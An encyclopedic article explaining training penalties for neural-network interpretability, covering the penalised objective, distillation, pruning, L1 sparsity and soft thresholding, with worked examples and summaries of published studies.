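# Training penalties for interpretability: model compression, L1 sparsity, tree regularisation, legibility and predictability

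## What is a soft penalty for interpretability?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm compares the network's predictions with the right answers on a set of examples, computes a score for the error (the loss), and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. This procedure does not reward networks that people can understand, and it usually produces thousands or billions of weights whose combined effect nobody can work out by inspecting them. One proposed remedy is to add an interpretability penalty to the loss. This second term grows when the model is harder to understand by some computable measure, and the algorithm minimises the two terms together. Researchers have used such penalties on classifiers and on models of patients in intensive care, and roboticists have used a similar term in planning robot movements.

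In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) divide the field into passive methods, which explain a network after training, and active methods, which change the training or the architecture. They note that most active methods are regularisation terms.

### The penalised objective

Regularisation adds a term to the loss to discourage some kinds of solution, usually to improve accuracy on new data. The textbook chapter *Weight Decay*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates it with two thermometers side by side in a room. A linear model that gives the two readings weights of 1 and 1 makes almost the same predictions as one with weights of 501 and −499, as long as the thermometers agree. On a small sample, the larger weights may fit slightly better because chance differences between the thermometers happen to match the errors in the data, but the model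 then fails badly on new readings. The sum of the squared weights is 2 for the first model and 500,002 for the second, so adding even a tiny multiple of that sum to the loss makes training favour the smaller weights.

An interpretability penalty keeps this form and swaps the measure:

minimise over θ: L(θ) + λ · Ω(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the task loss and Ω for the penalised measure, a computable proxy for interpretability that is high when a model is hard to understand. The penalty strength λ, zero or positive, sets how much task loss can be traded for a lower penalty. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect, and as λ grows without limit the task loss stops mattering. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) uses this objective and leaves the penalty unspecified, so that the same formula covers both the old regularisers and a new one for interpretability.

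A statistician who regularises for accuracy can check the choice of λ on held-out data, but held-out accuracy cannot show whether λ was large enough to make the model understandable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) traces the demand for interpretability to a similar gap. Standard scores are calculated from only predictions and correct answers, so people who also ask for interpretability must care about something those scores leave out.

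Suppose training could end at either of two models. Model A has loss 0.30 and Ω = 20, and model B has loss 0.33 and Ω = 5, where Ω might be the number of yes-or-no tests a person must work through to reach a prediction. The totals are 0.30 + 20λ for A and 0.33 + 5λ for B, so B has the lower total only if 15λ > 0.03, or λ > 0.002. At λ = 0.001, A has the lower total (0.320 against 0.335), as it would without the penalty. At λ = 0.01, B has the lower total (0.38 against 0.50).

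The threshold of 0.002 applies only to this pair of models. If B's loss were 0.45, λ would have to exceed 0.01. A designer who used λ = 0.005 in both cases would get Ω = 5 in the first and Ω = 20 in the second. The penalty is soft because it discourages an undesired property without forbidding it, so no value of λ sets a ceiling on Ω in advance.

### Soft penalty against hard constraint

A hard constraint is a limit the model must satisfy, such as a maximum number of non-zero weights or a requirement that the model be a small decision tree. The designer sets the limit (say, Ω ≤ 12) and looks for the model with the lowest loss within it.

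Even with the best choice of λ, a penalty may not select the same model as a ceiling. A third model, C, with loss 0.32 and Ω = 12, would be the best of the three under the ceiling of 12. But C beats A only if λ exceeds 0.0025, and beats B only if λ is below about 0.0014, so no λ selects it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the point with a one-variable problem, which is to minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some level. Whatever the coefficient, the penalised minimum is at an end of the interval. One end violates the limit, and the other satisfies it with a higher loss than necessary. In general, a fixed coefficient can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the curve of loss against penalty, and that curve is not guaranteed to be convex for neural networks.

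Even where a suitable coefficient exists, finding it costs training runs. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, the target was a network with half of its weights at zero, and a search over coefficients took seven full runs to land within a percentage point. In another, they required a classifier's average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. None of 20 coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, hit the target. Their alternative lets the coefficient move during training, up while the model violates the limit and down once there is slack. It hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, with 84% accuracy, against 74% for the nearest fixed penalty. (This adaptive method pursues a limit and can still miss it. Only a limit in the structure of the model holds by construction.)

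Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and for proxy quantities with no clear threshold, and interpretability is usually both. Nobody knows whether a doctor stops being able to follow a model at eight tests or at fifteen, so a limit of ten would be more precise than our knowledge justifies. But a soft penalty makes developers less accountable. The level of Ω is a by-product of training, so a developer who lowers λ to gain a little accuracy can describe the change as routine tuning.

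Papers do not always use these terms so strictly. *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data* (2026) applies the penalised objective to a network that predicts cancer survival. It describes the coefficient as the strength of an "interpretability constraint", where zero means no requirement and larger values enforce more interpretability. This constraint is a soft penalty as the term is used here.

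### Is there a simpler network to find?

All of this assumes that a model like B exists, with nearly the same loss as A and a much lower Ω. Interpretability penalties rely on the premise that many different networks fit the same data about equally well, so training might reach one that is easier to understand with little increase in loss. The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of equally good models the Rashomon effect in 2001.

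There is good current evidence that networks show the effect. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks on each of five standard datasets, varying only random factors in training, such as the initial weights or the order of the examples. Networks with nearly equal accuracy disagreed about individual inputs. Even when they agreed, methods that score the importance of each input feature often identified different features as important. This evidence is not enough to support the premise, because a hundred networks can differ from one another and all be equally unreadable.

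*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a large set of good models must include simple ones, and Rudin (2025) retells the reasoning in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. A model counts as good if its loss is within a small tolerance of the best. The argument assumes that some simpler class of functions approximates the complex class well, so that each complex function has a simple one within a distance δ. If the set of good models contains a ball of radius δ, then the simple function close to the ball's centre also lies in the ball and is therefore a good model. The more separate balls the set can hold, the more simple models it must contain.

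Rudin ties the size of the set to noise in the outcomes, so it may not always be roomy enough. When she worked on predicting manhole fires in New York, no complex method improved on logistic regression, one of the simplest models in statistics. She allows that the effect may be weaker in vision and language, where the input largely determines the right answer. This is slightly awkward for interpretability penalties, because their premise is best supported on noisy tabular data, where a designer could often fit a small model directly instead of training a network. Even so, Wu and colleagues found stand-alone decision trees noticeably less accurate than their penalised networks on medical data. In a longer paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) concede that for many domains no solution may be both accurate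 and simple enough to follow.

For language models, some evidence now points the other way. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) added a layer of human-readable concepts to language models and trained it alongside the ordinary objective. This lowered performance by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of computing power. Their model of eight billion weights came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The method changes the architecture as well as the loss, so it is not a clean test of a penalty. It gives people concepts they can name and adjust, though they still can't work through the eight billion weights by hand.

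### Explaining a network afterwards

The main alternative to an interpretability penalty is to train the network as usual and explain it later. A classic method fits a decision tree to the trained network's predictions and presents the tree as the explanation. Lipton points out that the network gives up no accuracy this way, but warns that such explanations can mislead. For example, a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, may look very different if a single pixel changes.

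Wu and colleagues make a more basic objection in the 2019 paper. Ordinary training does not favour simple networks, so a network's decision rule may be far too complex for any small tree to represent accurately, and explaining it with a small tree would then oversimplify it. A penalty makes the network itself simpler. The two approaches can also be combined. Tree regularisation penalises a network for needing a large tree, and people then read the tree.

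### Three things the word "interpretable" covers

So far "easier to understand" has stood in for at least three different abilities.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person with the input and the weights can "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, and he concludes that neither linear models nor decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree is harder to simulate than a compact network. He also distinguishes the size of the model from the work needed for one prediction, because a tree with thousands of nodes may need only a dozen tests for any given case.

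A person may be able to read a model's internal parts without simulating the whole model. Lipton calls this decomposability, which requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. Zhang and colleagues use roughly this standard, and count the Linux source code as interpretable even though it would overwhelm any one developer. Readable parts can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

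Interpretability can also mean that an agent's behaviour makes its intention easy to discern. In *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, Persiani and Hellström (2022) distinguish this from insight into the agent's mechanism, which an expert gains by inspection. For example, a robot arm can make its goal obvious to a bystander even if its controller is entirely opaque.

The families of methods aim at different abilities.

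| Family | Penalised measure or limit | What a person should gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model compression: distillation (training a small model to copy a large one) and pruning (removing weights) | Size of the model, often as a fixed limit | Mainly a smaller, cheaper model; easier reading is a hoped-for side effect |
| L1 sparsity | Sum of the absolute weights | Fewer internal parts to read |
| Tree regularisation | Average number of tests in a tree that imitates the network | The ability to simulate a prediction |
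| Legibility and predictability | How slowly an observer infers the goal, or how far the motion departs from what the observer expects | The ability to read behaviour |

The formula has the same form for a robot's motion, but θ is the path of the movement and the task loss is a quantity to minimise, such as the length of that path.

### Weak interpretability

When λ moves training from model A to model B, we know that Ω fell from 20 to 5, but not whether anyone understands B better. Weak interpretability here means improvement on a measure linked to understanding, with no guarantee that a person can follow what the model computes. Wu and colleagues made this point about older methods, writing that compression and penalties on weights sometimes make a network more interpretable but are not guaranteed to. Three questions show how far a given method goes beyond weak interpretability.

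The measure being penalised may not track how well people understand the model. *Weight Decay* gives the example of restating a length in millimetres instead of metres, which divides its weight by a thousand and its squared penalty by a million but leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Checking the measure against people is difficult because simulatability has no standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) scored people on multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas an earlier study recorded how far people's own estimates were from the correct number.

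An explanation can be tested by how well it matches the model. For a tree that imitates a network, the usual check is fidelity, the share of test examples on which the two give the same prediction. At 90% fidelity, the tree's account of the network is wrong for one test example in ten. Agreement on the other nine is weaker evidence of a correct explanation than it seems, because the networks that Apicella and colleagues trained could reach the same answer from different features. For a robot, the equivalent check compares the inferences that real bystanders draw with those that the planner's model of an observer predicts.

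A soft penalty doesn't guarantee any particular value of Ω, even on the training data. A hard constraint can, but some limits depend on the data. For example, an average number of tests computed over the training patients may be higher for patients at another hospital. A limit on the number of non-zero weights holds on any data, but people may still be unable to understand a network that meets it.

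## Does making a model smaller make it easier to understand?

Model compression replaces a large model with a smaller one that makes nearly the same predictions. The smaller model might be easier to understand because it has fewer parts to inspect.

*Model Compression* (Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil, 2006) describes a way to compress an ensemble, which combines the predictions of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, into a single faster model, usually without a significant loss of accuracy. Ensembles were often the most accurate models available, but they were too large and slow for a search engine, a handheld organiser or a hearing aid. The method was designed to save storage and speed up predictions, and did not aim to make models easier to read.

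### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, generalised the method and called it distillation. A large "teacher" model labels the training examples, and a smaller "student" learns from those labels. The teacher's labels are more informative than ordinary ones, which name only the right answer, because they give a probability for every class. For a picture of a BMW, a good teacher gives "garbage truck" a low probability, but a much higher one than it gives "carrot".

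A confident teacher's small probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues enlarge them with a setting called the temperature, T. The last layer of a classifier produces a score z_i (a logit) for each class i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Classifiers normally use a temperature of T = 1. Suppose a teacher gives three classes the logits 5, 2 and 0. At T = 1, the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At T = 4, dividing the logits by 4 gives 1.25, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 57%, 27% and 16%. The order is the same, but the second and third classes now have enough probability to affect training.

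The student trains at the same temperature, on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − w) · T² · H(p_T, q_T) + w · H(y, q_1)

Here p_T and q_T are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, q_1 is q_T at T = 1, and y is the correct answer. H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target. The gradients from the teacher's labels shrink roughly as 1/T², so the factor T² compensates for this. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a small w, which made the student learn mostly from the teacher. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

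A student with logits 5, 0 and 2 shows the effect of temperature. It picks the same class as the teacher but swaps the logits of the other two. At T = 1, its first loss term is only 0.08 higher than that of a student that matches the teacher. At T = 4, after multiplication by T², the difference is 0.85, about ten times larger. At very high temperatures, the loss becomes equivalent to the squared difference between the two sets of logits (once each set is shifted to average zero), which is what Buciluǎ and colleagues had minimised.

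### In what sense is a teacher a regulariser?

The distillation loss closely resembles the penalised objective, with departure from the teacher as the penalty, and it can prevent overfitting as a penalty on large weights does. Hinton and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and it made 146 errors on the test images. When they also trained it to match a larger network's soft labels, with no other regularisation, it made 74 errors, compared with 67 for the larger network.

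The effect was also large in speech recognition. A network with 85 million weights reached 44.5% accuracy on new speech after training on 3% of the usual data with ordinary labels. When trained on the same 3% with labels from a teacher model that had learned from all the data, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% that ordinary training achieved with the full set.

Label smoothing, an older regulariser, moves a little probability from the correct answer to the other classes. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) notes that this is equivalent to distillation from a teacher that gives every class the same probability.

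But this regulariser encourages the student to match the outputs of a network that nobody can read, and nothing in the loss rewards it for computing those outputs in a way that people can follow. Any gain in readability has to come from the designer's choice of student model, which is a hard constraint set before training starts.

### Students that people can read

The student can be a decision tree. Ten years before *Model Compression*, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) described TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a tree from a network's predictions. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms run short of data near the bottom of the tree because every split divides the examples among the branches. TREPAN can generate new examples that satisfy all the tests higher up the branch and label them with the network, so it bases every split on at least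 1,000 examples. It expands the node where the tree can gain the most fidelity to the network, calculated as the share of examples that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.

A test in the tree may take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold". Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes and compared them with trees built by C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the data.

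| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Extracted tree accuracy | Fidelity of extracted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on the promoters task may be due to chance. This is evidence that a network can help produce a more accurate readable model. It is less certain that the trees were easy to understand, because Craven and Shavlik found comprehensibility "problematic to measure" and used tree size instead.

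TREPAN uses only the network's outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that also uses the network's internal representation, and proves that the algorithm can find a decision tree in polynomial time, faster than the best known methods that learn from data or queries. The proof assumes that the representation encodes the tree's intermediate steps linearly, which may not be true of a given network.

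Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a tree that gradient descent can train. Each internal node has a learned filter, which is one weight for every part of the input. The node multiplies the input x by its filter w, adds a constant b, and squashes the result into a probability of taking the right-hand branch:

p(x) = σ(x · w + b)

Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities. To make a prediction, Frosst and Hinton used only the leaf that the input was most likely to reach. Averaging over all the leaves was marginally more accurate, but explaining the result would have involved every node in the tree.

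On MNIST, a decision tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the data alone and 96.76% when also trained on a neural network's predictions, a method called distillation. The network reached 99.21%, so distillation closed about half the gap. Distillation closed less of the gap on a dataset of letters described by numerical attributes, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0% and the teacher, an ensemble of networks, reached 95.9%.

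The filters can be informative. One node near the bottom of a digit tree separates 3s from 8s by checking for the two strokes that would close a 3 into an 8. In a tree trained on the game Connect 4, the first filter separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. However, an MNIST image has 784 pixels and a path has eight filters, so a person would need more than 6,000 multiplications to work through one prediction, which is far too many for the tree to count as simulatable. Frosst and Hinton show pictures of the filters but did not test whether anyone could use them to predict the tree's output.

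### How closely does a student match its teacher?

Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network. If the tree disagrees with the network, it may lose accuracy, but the path through the tree still accurately shows how the tree decided. But if the network stays in use and the tree serves to explain it, every disagreement is an error in the explanation.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that a student often disagrees with its teacher even when they have the same architecture, which makes a perfect copy possible. With a small network on MNIST, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. With ResNet-56, a larger image classifier, on 100 categories of small photographs, agreement stayed below 80%. When the teacher was an ensemble of five such networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement. On ImageNet,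 a much larger collection of photographs, agreement was between 80% and 90%.

Even these numbers overstate how closely distillation makes a student match its teacher, because two accurate models agree on many inputs simply by both being right. Stanton and colleagues checked for this by measuring how well a student matched a teacher it had never learned from. The agreement was often nearly as good as with the student's own teacher.

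The main cause was optimisation. In a simplified experiment, the student matched its teacher on only 79% of the training images after the usual amount of training, and on 83% after more than sixteen times as much. When Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of 37.5% teacher weights and 62.5% random weights, agreement rose to nearly 100%, but it did not when they used only 25% teacher weights. The training algorithm could find the matching solution only if it started nearby. A smaller student or a tree can't start from its teacher's weights.

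Imperfect copying may do no harm if the goal is accuracy. Students with the same architecture as their teacher sometimes outperformed it, which they could not have done by copying it exactly. The later *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students trained on small datasets gained more accuracy when they matched the teacher more closely, though agreement never reached 100%.

### Pruning

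Pruning shrinks the original network instead of training a new one. Magnitude pruning, the simplest version, ranks the weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero. Pruning half of the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.02 leaves 0.9, 0, 0.4 and 0. Accuracy usually drops, so the engineer retrains the remaining weights and may then prune again. If each round removes 20% of what is left, 16.8% of the weights remain after eight rounds. (An L1 penalty is another route to sparsity, because it pushes weights towards zero during training.)

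*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) gives reasons why pruning could make a network either easier or harder to interpret. Removing unnecessary weights might reveal a simpler function that they obscured. But a network with fewer weights might have to squeeze its concepts together, which would make them harder to recognise.

They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, and tested 2,048 units in its last group of layers. They used network dissection, which compares the areas of an image where a unit responds strongly with areas that people have labelled as something, such as a dog or a striped texture. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the two areas combined.

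The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. It then declined gradually, at roughly the point where accuracy also began to fall. Frankle and Bau report that the number barely fell until over 90% of the weights were gone. All three networks they trained showed this pattern. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units still counted as interpretable, and about 70% of those matched the same concept as before.

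So pruning neither helped nor hurt interpretability by this measure. But network dissection examines units one at a time, and pruning individual weights leaves the number of units unchanged. If pruning helps by leaving fewer connections to trace between units, this test would not detect it. Even then, the 16.8% of ResNet-50's weights that remain would number more than four million.

### Other measures on image networks

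von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned another image classifier, GoogLeNet, in three ways: by removing individual weights, whole filters, or the input connections of filters. They scored interpretability by an automatic measure of how similar the images that strongly activate a unit are to one another. The correlation between this score and the share of weights removed was 0.092, which is practically no relationship.

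Doubts about the score weaken this null result. Pruned networks that had not been retrained could still score highly even though their accuracy was about 0.1%, which is chance level for ImageNet's thousand categories. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that high scores and poor accuracy are compatible, since a unit that responds only to a colour is easy to understand but may be useless for telling animals apart. The score measures whether people could guess what activates a unit, which is little evidence of how the network reaches its decisions.

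In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025) pruned four image classifiers in steps of 20% and measured how much of each saliency map's highlighting fell on the object that people had outlined in the image. ResNet18 had a "sweet spot", where both accuracy and saliency scores improved, with 15% of its weights removed, and ResNet50 had one with 25.8% removed. SwinV2 had a partial sweet spot at 50%, and ViT-B/32 had none. They conclude that pruning generally degrades interpretability, although the two ResNets' saliency scores often held steady or rose as accuracy fell.

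The sweet spots are encouraging for light pruning, but they depend on the architecture, and a network with 85% of its weights left is hardly smaller. The measure also fails to separate whether the network uses sensible evidence from whether the explanation is accurate. If the network relied on the background, a map that highlights the background is correct but still scores badly.

One can also train a narrow network from the start instead of pruning a large one. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) compared narrow and wide versions of two image classifiers by generating pictures that strongly activate individual units, and treated smoother pictures as more interpretable. The wide ResNet18 had 16 times as many units per layer as the narrow one, but the narrow version's pictures were clearly smoother in only one of four blocks. In Inception-v3, where the widths differed fourfold,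 the narrow network's pictures were smoother in four of the twelve layers tested and the wide network's in two. The test was small, covering eight units per layer with no human judges, but it gives little support to the idea that narrow networks are easier to interpret.

### Pruned language models

Recent research on language models is mostly about whether existing interpretability tools still work after compression. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for.

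Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, applied autoencoders trained on intact language models to the same models with half their weights removed. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, magnitude pruning barely changed a standard measure of how well the autoencoder preserves the model's predictions (0.989 before, 0.964 after). But researchers also use features to intervene, for example by switching off the features for a concept to see whether the model loses only that concept. The score for this selective removal fell by 79%, and a score for removing an unwanted association fell by 57%, so the standard measure alone was not enough to show whether the autoencoder still worked.

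Magnitude pruning does this damage because it ignores the inputs. A weight of 0.1 on an input that is typically 50 contributes 5 to the next layer, and a weight of 1 on an input that is typically 0.2 contributes 0.2, but magnitude pruning removes the first weight before the second. The Wanda method ranks weights by their size times the typical size of their input, and with it the same two scores fell by 28% and 21%. The earlier *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) also found that autoencoders worked well on models pruned with Wanda. This finding is useful to anyone who has already analysed the full model, but it cannot show that the pruned model is easier to read.

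Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, came closer to that question by training new autoencoders on the pruned models. If pruning simplifies a model's internal activity, a new autoencoder should reconstruct more of it. When Wanda removed 60% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, the share of activity that the autoencoder could not reconstruct fell from 37% to 24%. However, the model's perplexity, which is higher the worse it predicts text, rose from 64 to more than 110,000, so the activity may have become simpler because the model had stopped working. In Llama 3.2 1B, magnitude pruning of half the weights raised the unreconstructed share from 36% to 49%. The mildest pruning of Llama, which left it working, hardly changed the share (36% to 37%). Borobia and colleagues did not retrain any of the models after pruning, so these results may not apply to retrained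 models.

They also found that rarely active features survive pruning much better than common ones. In Gemma 3 with 30% of weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a close match in the autoencoder trained after pruning, against 15% of the most common fifth. They suggest that pruning destroys generic features more readily than specialised ones. But the difference might instead come from how the autoencoders were initialised. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features. If the autoencoders before and after pruning started from the same random values, rare features might match simply because training had changed them least.

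Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, shrinks a model without removing any weights. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports how 48 people rated the explanations that full-precision and quantised models wrote for their own answers. The study includes human judgement, which the pruning studies lack, but it tests how well models write explanations, and a model could write excellent ones while its weights remained impossible to follow.

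### Why fewer parameters need not mean a simpler computation

Extremely small models are easier to understand, since a person can work through a formula with four coefficients. The compressed networks in these studies are much larger, and there is no reason to expect models to become steadily easier to understand as they shrink from four million weights to four.

One reason a smaller model may not be easier to understand is that compression removes the parts that contribute least to its outputs. Casper and colleagues found that doubling a network's width usually more than doubled either the number of units that could be removed with little effect on its outputs or the number that duplicated combinations of other units. Removing these units leaves less to examine, but the computation that was hard to follow remains.

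Compression can also pack more information into each remaining unit. Suppose a network keeps two yes-or-no facts, a and b, in separate units. A smaller network could store both in one unit with the value a + 2b, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. No information is lost, but a reader who sees a 3 must know the code to interpret it, and later layers need extra steps to separate the facts. Many researchers think real networks do something like this, representing more features than they have units, which would explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things.

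Even a decision tree's size depends on which parts are counted. On the promoter task, Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees had fewer internal nodes than the C4.5 trees (9.2 against 11.2 on average) but about twice as many conditions (23.8 against 11.2), because each node could test several at once. A size penalty would therefore favour the extracted trees if it counted nodes, but the C4.5 trees if it counted conditions.

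Even when a smaller model is simpler, it may compute something different from the original. Casper and colleagues describe a dataset in which the first bit of every input records whether the number of ones among the other N bits is odd or even. A network can get every label right by reading the first bit with one unit, or by checking the other bits with 2^N units, which is 1,024 units for N = 10. If the large network were the teacher and the one-unit network its student, the student would have perfect fidelity on this data and be trivial to understand. But it would be a wrong explanation of the teacher, and the two would give different answers on any input whose first bit did not match the rest.

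## What does an L1 penalty change inside a network?

L1 training penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a weight stays away from zero only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. This happens while the network is learning, whereas pruning removes weights after the network has learned to use them.

Robert Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed a form of this penalty, called the lasso, for linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. He wanted models that were more accurate on new data and that people could interpret, since an analyst with many inputs often hopes to find the few with the strongest effects. Subset selection keeps only the best subset of inputs, but a small change in the data can produce a very different model. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights, is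 more stable but sets none of them to zero. He designed the lasso to combine the advantages of both. On data from men about to have their prostates removed, it kept three of eight measurements for predicting the level of a protein in the blood, the same three that subset selection chose.

The original lasso set a hard limit on the sum of the absolute weights. Ryan Tibshirani notes in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression* that every such limit has a matching penalty strength λ that gives the same model. Linear regression therefore avoids the problem Ramirez and colleagues raised, where no fixed coefficient selects the model a designer wants. This equivalence between limit and penalty depends on the problem being convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), and the loss of a deep network is not convex.

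### Soft thresholding

The effect is easiest to see with a single weight w. Let a be the value that fits the data best, and suppose the error grows with the squared distance from it:

minimise over w: ½(w − a)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − a + λ, which is zero at w = a − λ. That solution is positive only if a is greater than λ. By the same reasoning, there is a negative solution at w = a + λ if a is less than −λ. When a lies between −λ and λ, moving away from zero in either direction adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error, so the minimum is at exactly zero. The three cases fit into one formula, which statisticians call soft thresholding:

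w = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

With λ = 0.3, the L1 penalty changes a value of 0.8 to 0.5 and a value of 0.2 to 0. The squared penalty (λ/2)w² gives w = a/(1 + λ), where a is the value without a penalty, so 0.8 becomes 0.615 and 0.2 becomes 0.154. It shrinks every weight by the same proportion and sets none to zero. The difference comes from the slope of each penalty near zero. At w = 0.01, the squared penalty has a slope of 0.003, while the L1 penalty has a slope of 0.3.

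In a regression with uncorrelated, suitably scaled inputs, the lasso applies soft thresholding to each weight separately. When inputs are correlated, the weights depend on one another, but the lasso still tends to set some of them to exactly zero.

### Why gradient descent misses zero

Plain gradient descent rarely finds those zeros. In the earlier example with a = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, the right answer is 0. If training has reached w = 0.01 with a step size of 0.1, the slope of the error is −0.19 and the slope of the penalty is 0.3, so the next step moves the weight down by 0.011, to −0.001. The penalty's slope then changes sign, and the following step moves the weight up to 0.049. The weight keeps drifting down past 0 and jumping back up, so it never settles.

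*Compressed Learning of Deep Neural Networks for OpenCL-Capable Embedded Systems* (2019) warns that such updates are unlikely to make any weight exactly zero, though some may come close. The usual fix is a proximal step. As *Make ℓ1 Regularization Effective in Training Sparse CNN* (2018) describes, the algorithm takes a gradient step on the error alone and then applies soft thresholding, with a threshold equal to the step size times λ. In the example, the gradient step moves the weight from 0.01 to 0.029, which is below the threshold of 0.03, so the weight becomes 0. The next gradient step moves it to 0.02, and thresholding returns it to 0, where it stays. *Memory Bounded Deep Convolutional Networks* (2014) notes that this update cannot move a weight past zero.

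A cruder option is to train with plain gradient descent and then round small weights to zero. *Sparse Online Learning via Truncated Gradient* (2008) uses this as a baseline. It argues that repeated rounding during training is too aggressive, so its own method shrinks the weights gradually.

A diagram that draws small weights as thin lines can look sparse even when none of the weights are zero, so it helps to check which method a paper used before trusting a picture of its sparse network. A thousand weights of 0.001, each too faint to see, still add 1 to a unit's total if their inputs all equal 1.

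### The same function at a lower cost

The size of a weight has a fixed meaning in a linear model whose inputs are on a common scale, but not in a deep network. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one of these units has an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1. It contributes 4x to the next layer when its input x is positive, and zero otherwise. Halving the incoming weight and doubling the outgoing one leaves this contribution unchanged for every x. The L1 penalty falls from 5 to 4, but the network computes the same function and is no easier to understand.

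Training can therefore lower the L1 penalty without simplifying anything, but only up to a point. Two weights whose product is 4 have a penalty of at least 4, and in general a pair with product c has a penalty of at least 2√c. With a squared penalty, half the sum of the two squares is never less than c. So once training has balanced the pair, a squared penalty on both weights acts on their product just as an L1 penalty would. The contrast between L1 and L2 in linear regression therefore partly disappears when a single layer is added.

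Rescaling cannot turn a non-zero weight into zero, but it affects which weights look small enough to remove. An incoming weight of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 100 have the same combined effect as two weights of 1, but setting weights with magnitude below 0.05 to zero would remove the connection in the first case and keep it in the second. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) addressed this problem in its own penalty by rescaling each unit's incoming weights to a standard length and adjusting its outgoing weights to compensate, so that equivalent versions of a unit get the same score.

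### Reading the weights that remain

Soft thresholding also shrinks the weights it keeps. In the example, the data favoured 0.8 and the model used 0.5. For a person who wants to know how the model makes a prediction, 0.5 is the correct number. A person who wants to know how strongly the input affects the outcome would be misled. (Analysts often get around this by using the lasso to choose the inputs and then refitting without the penalty.)

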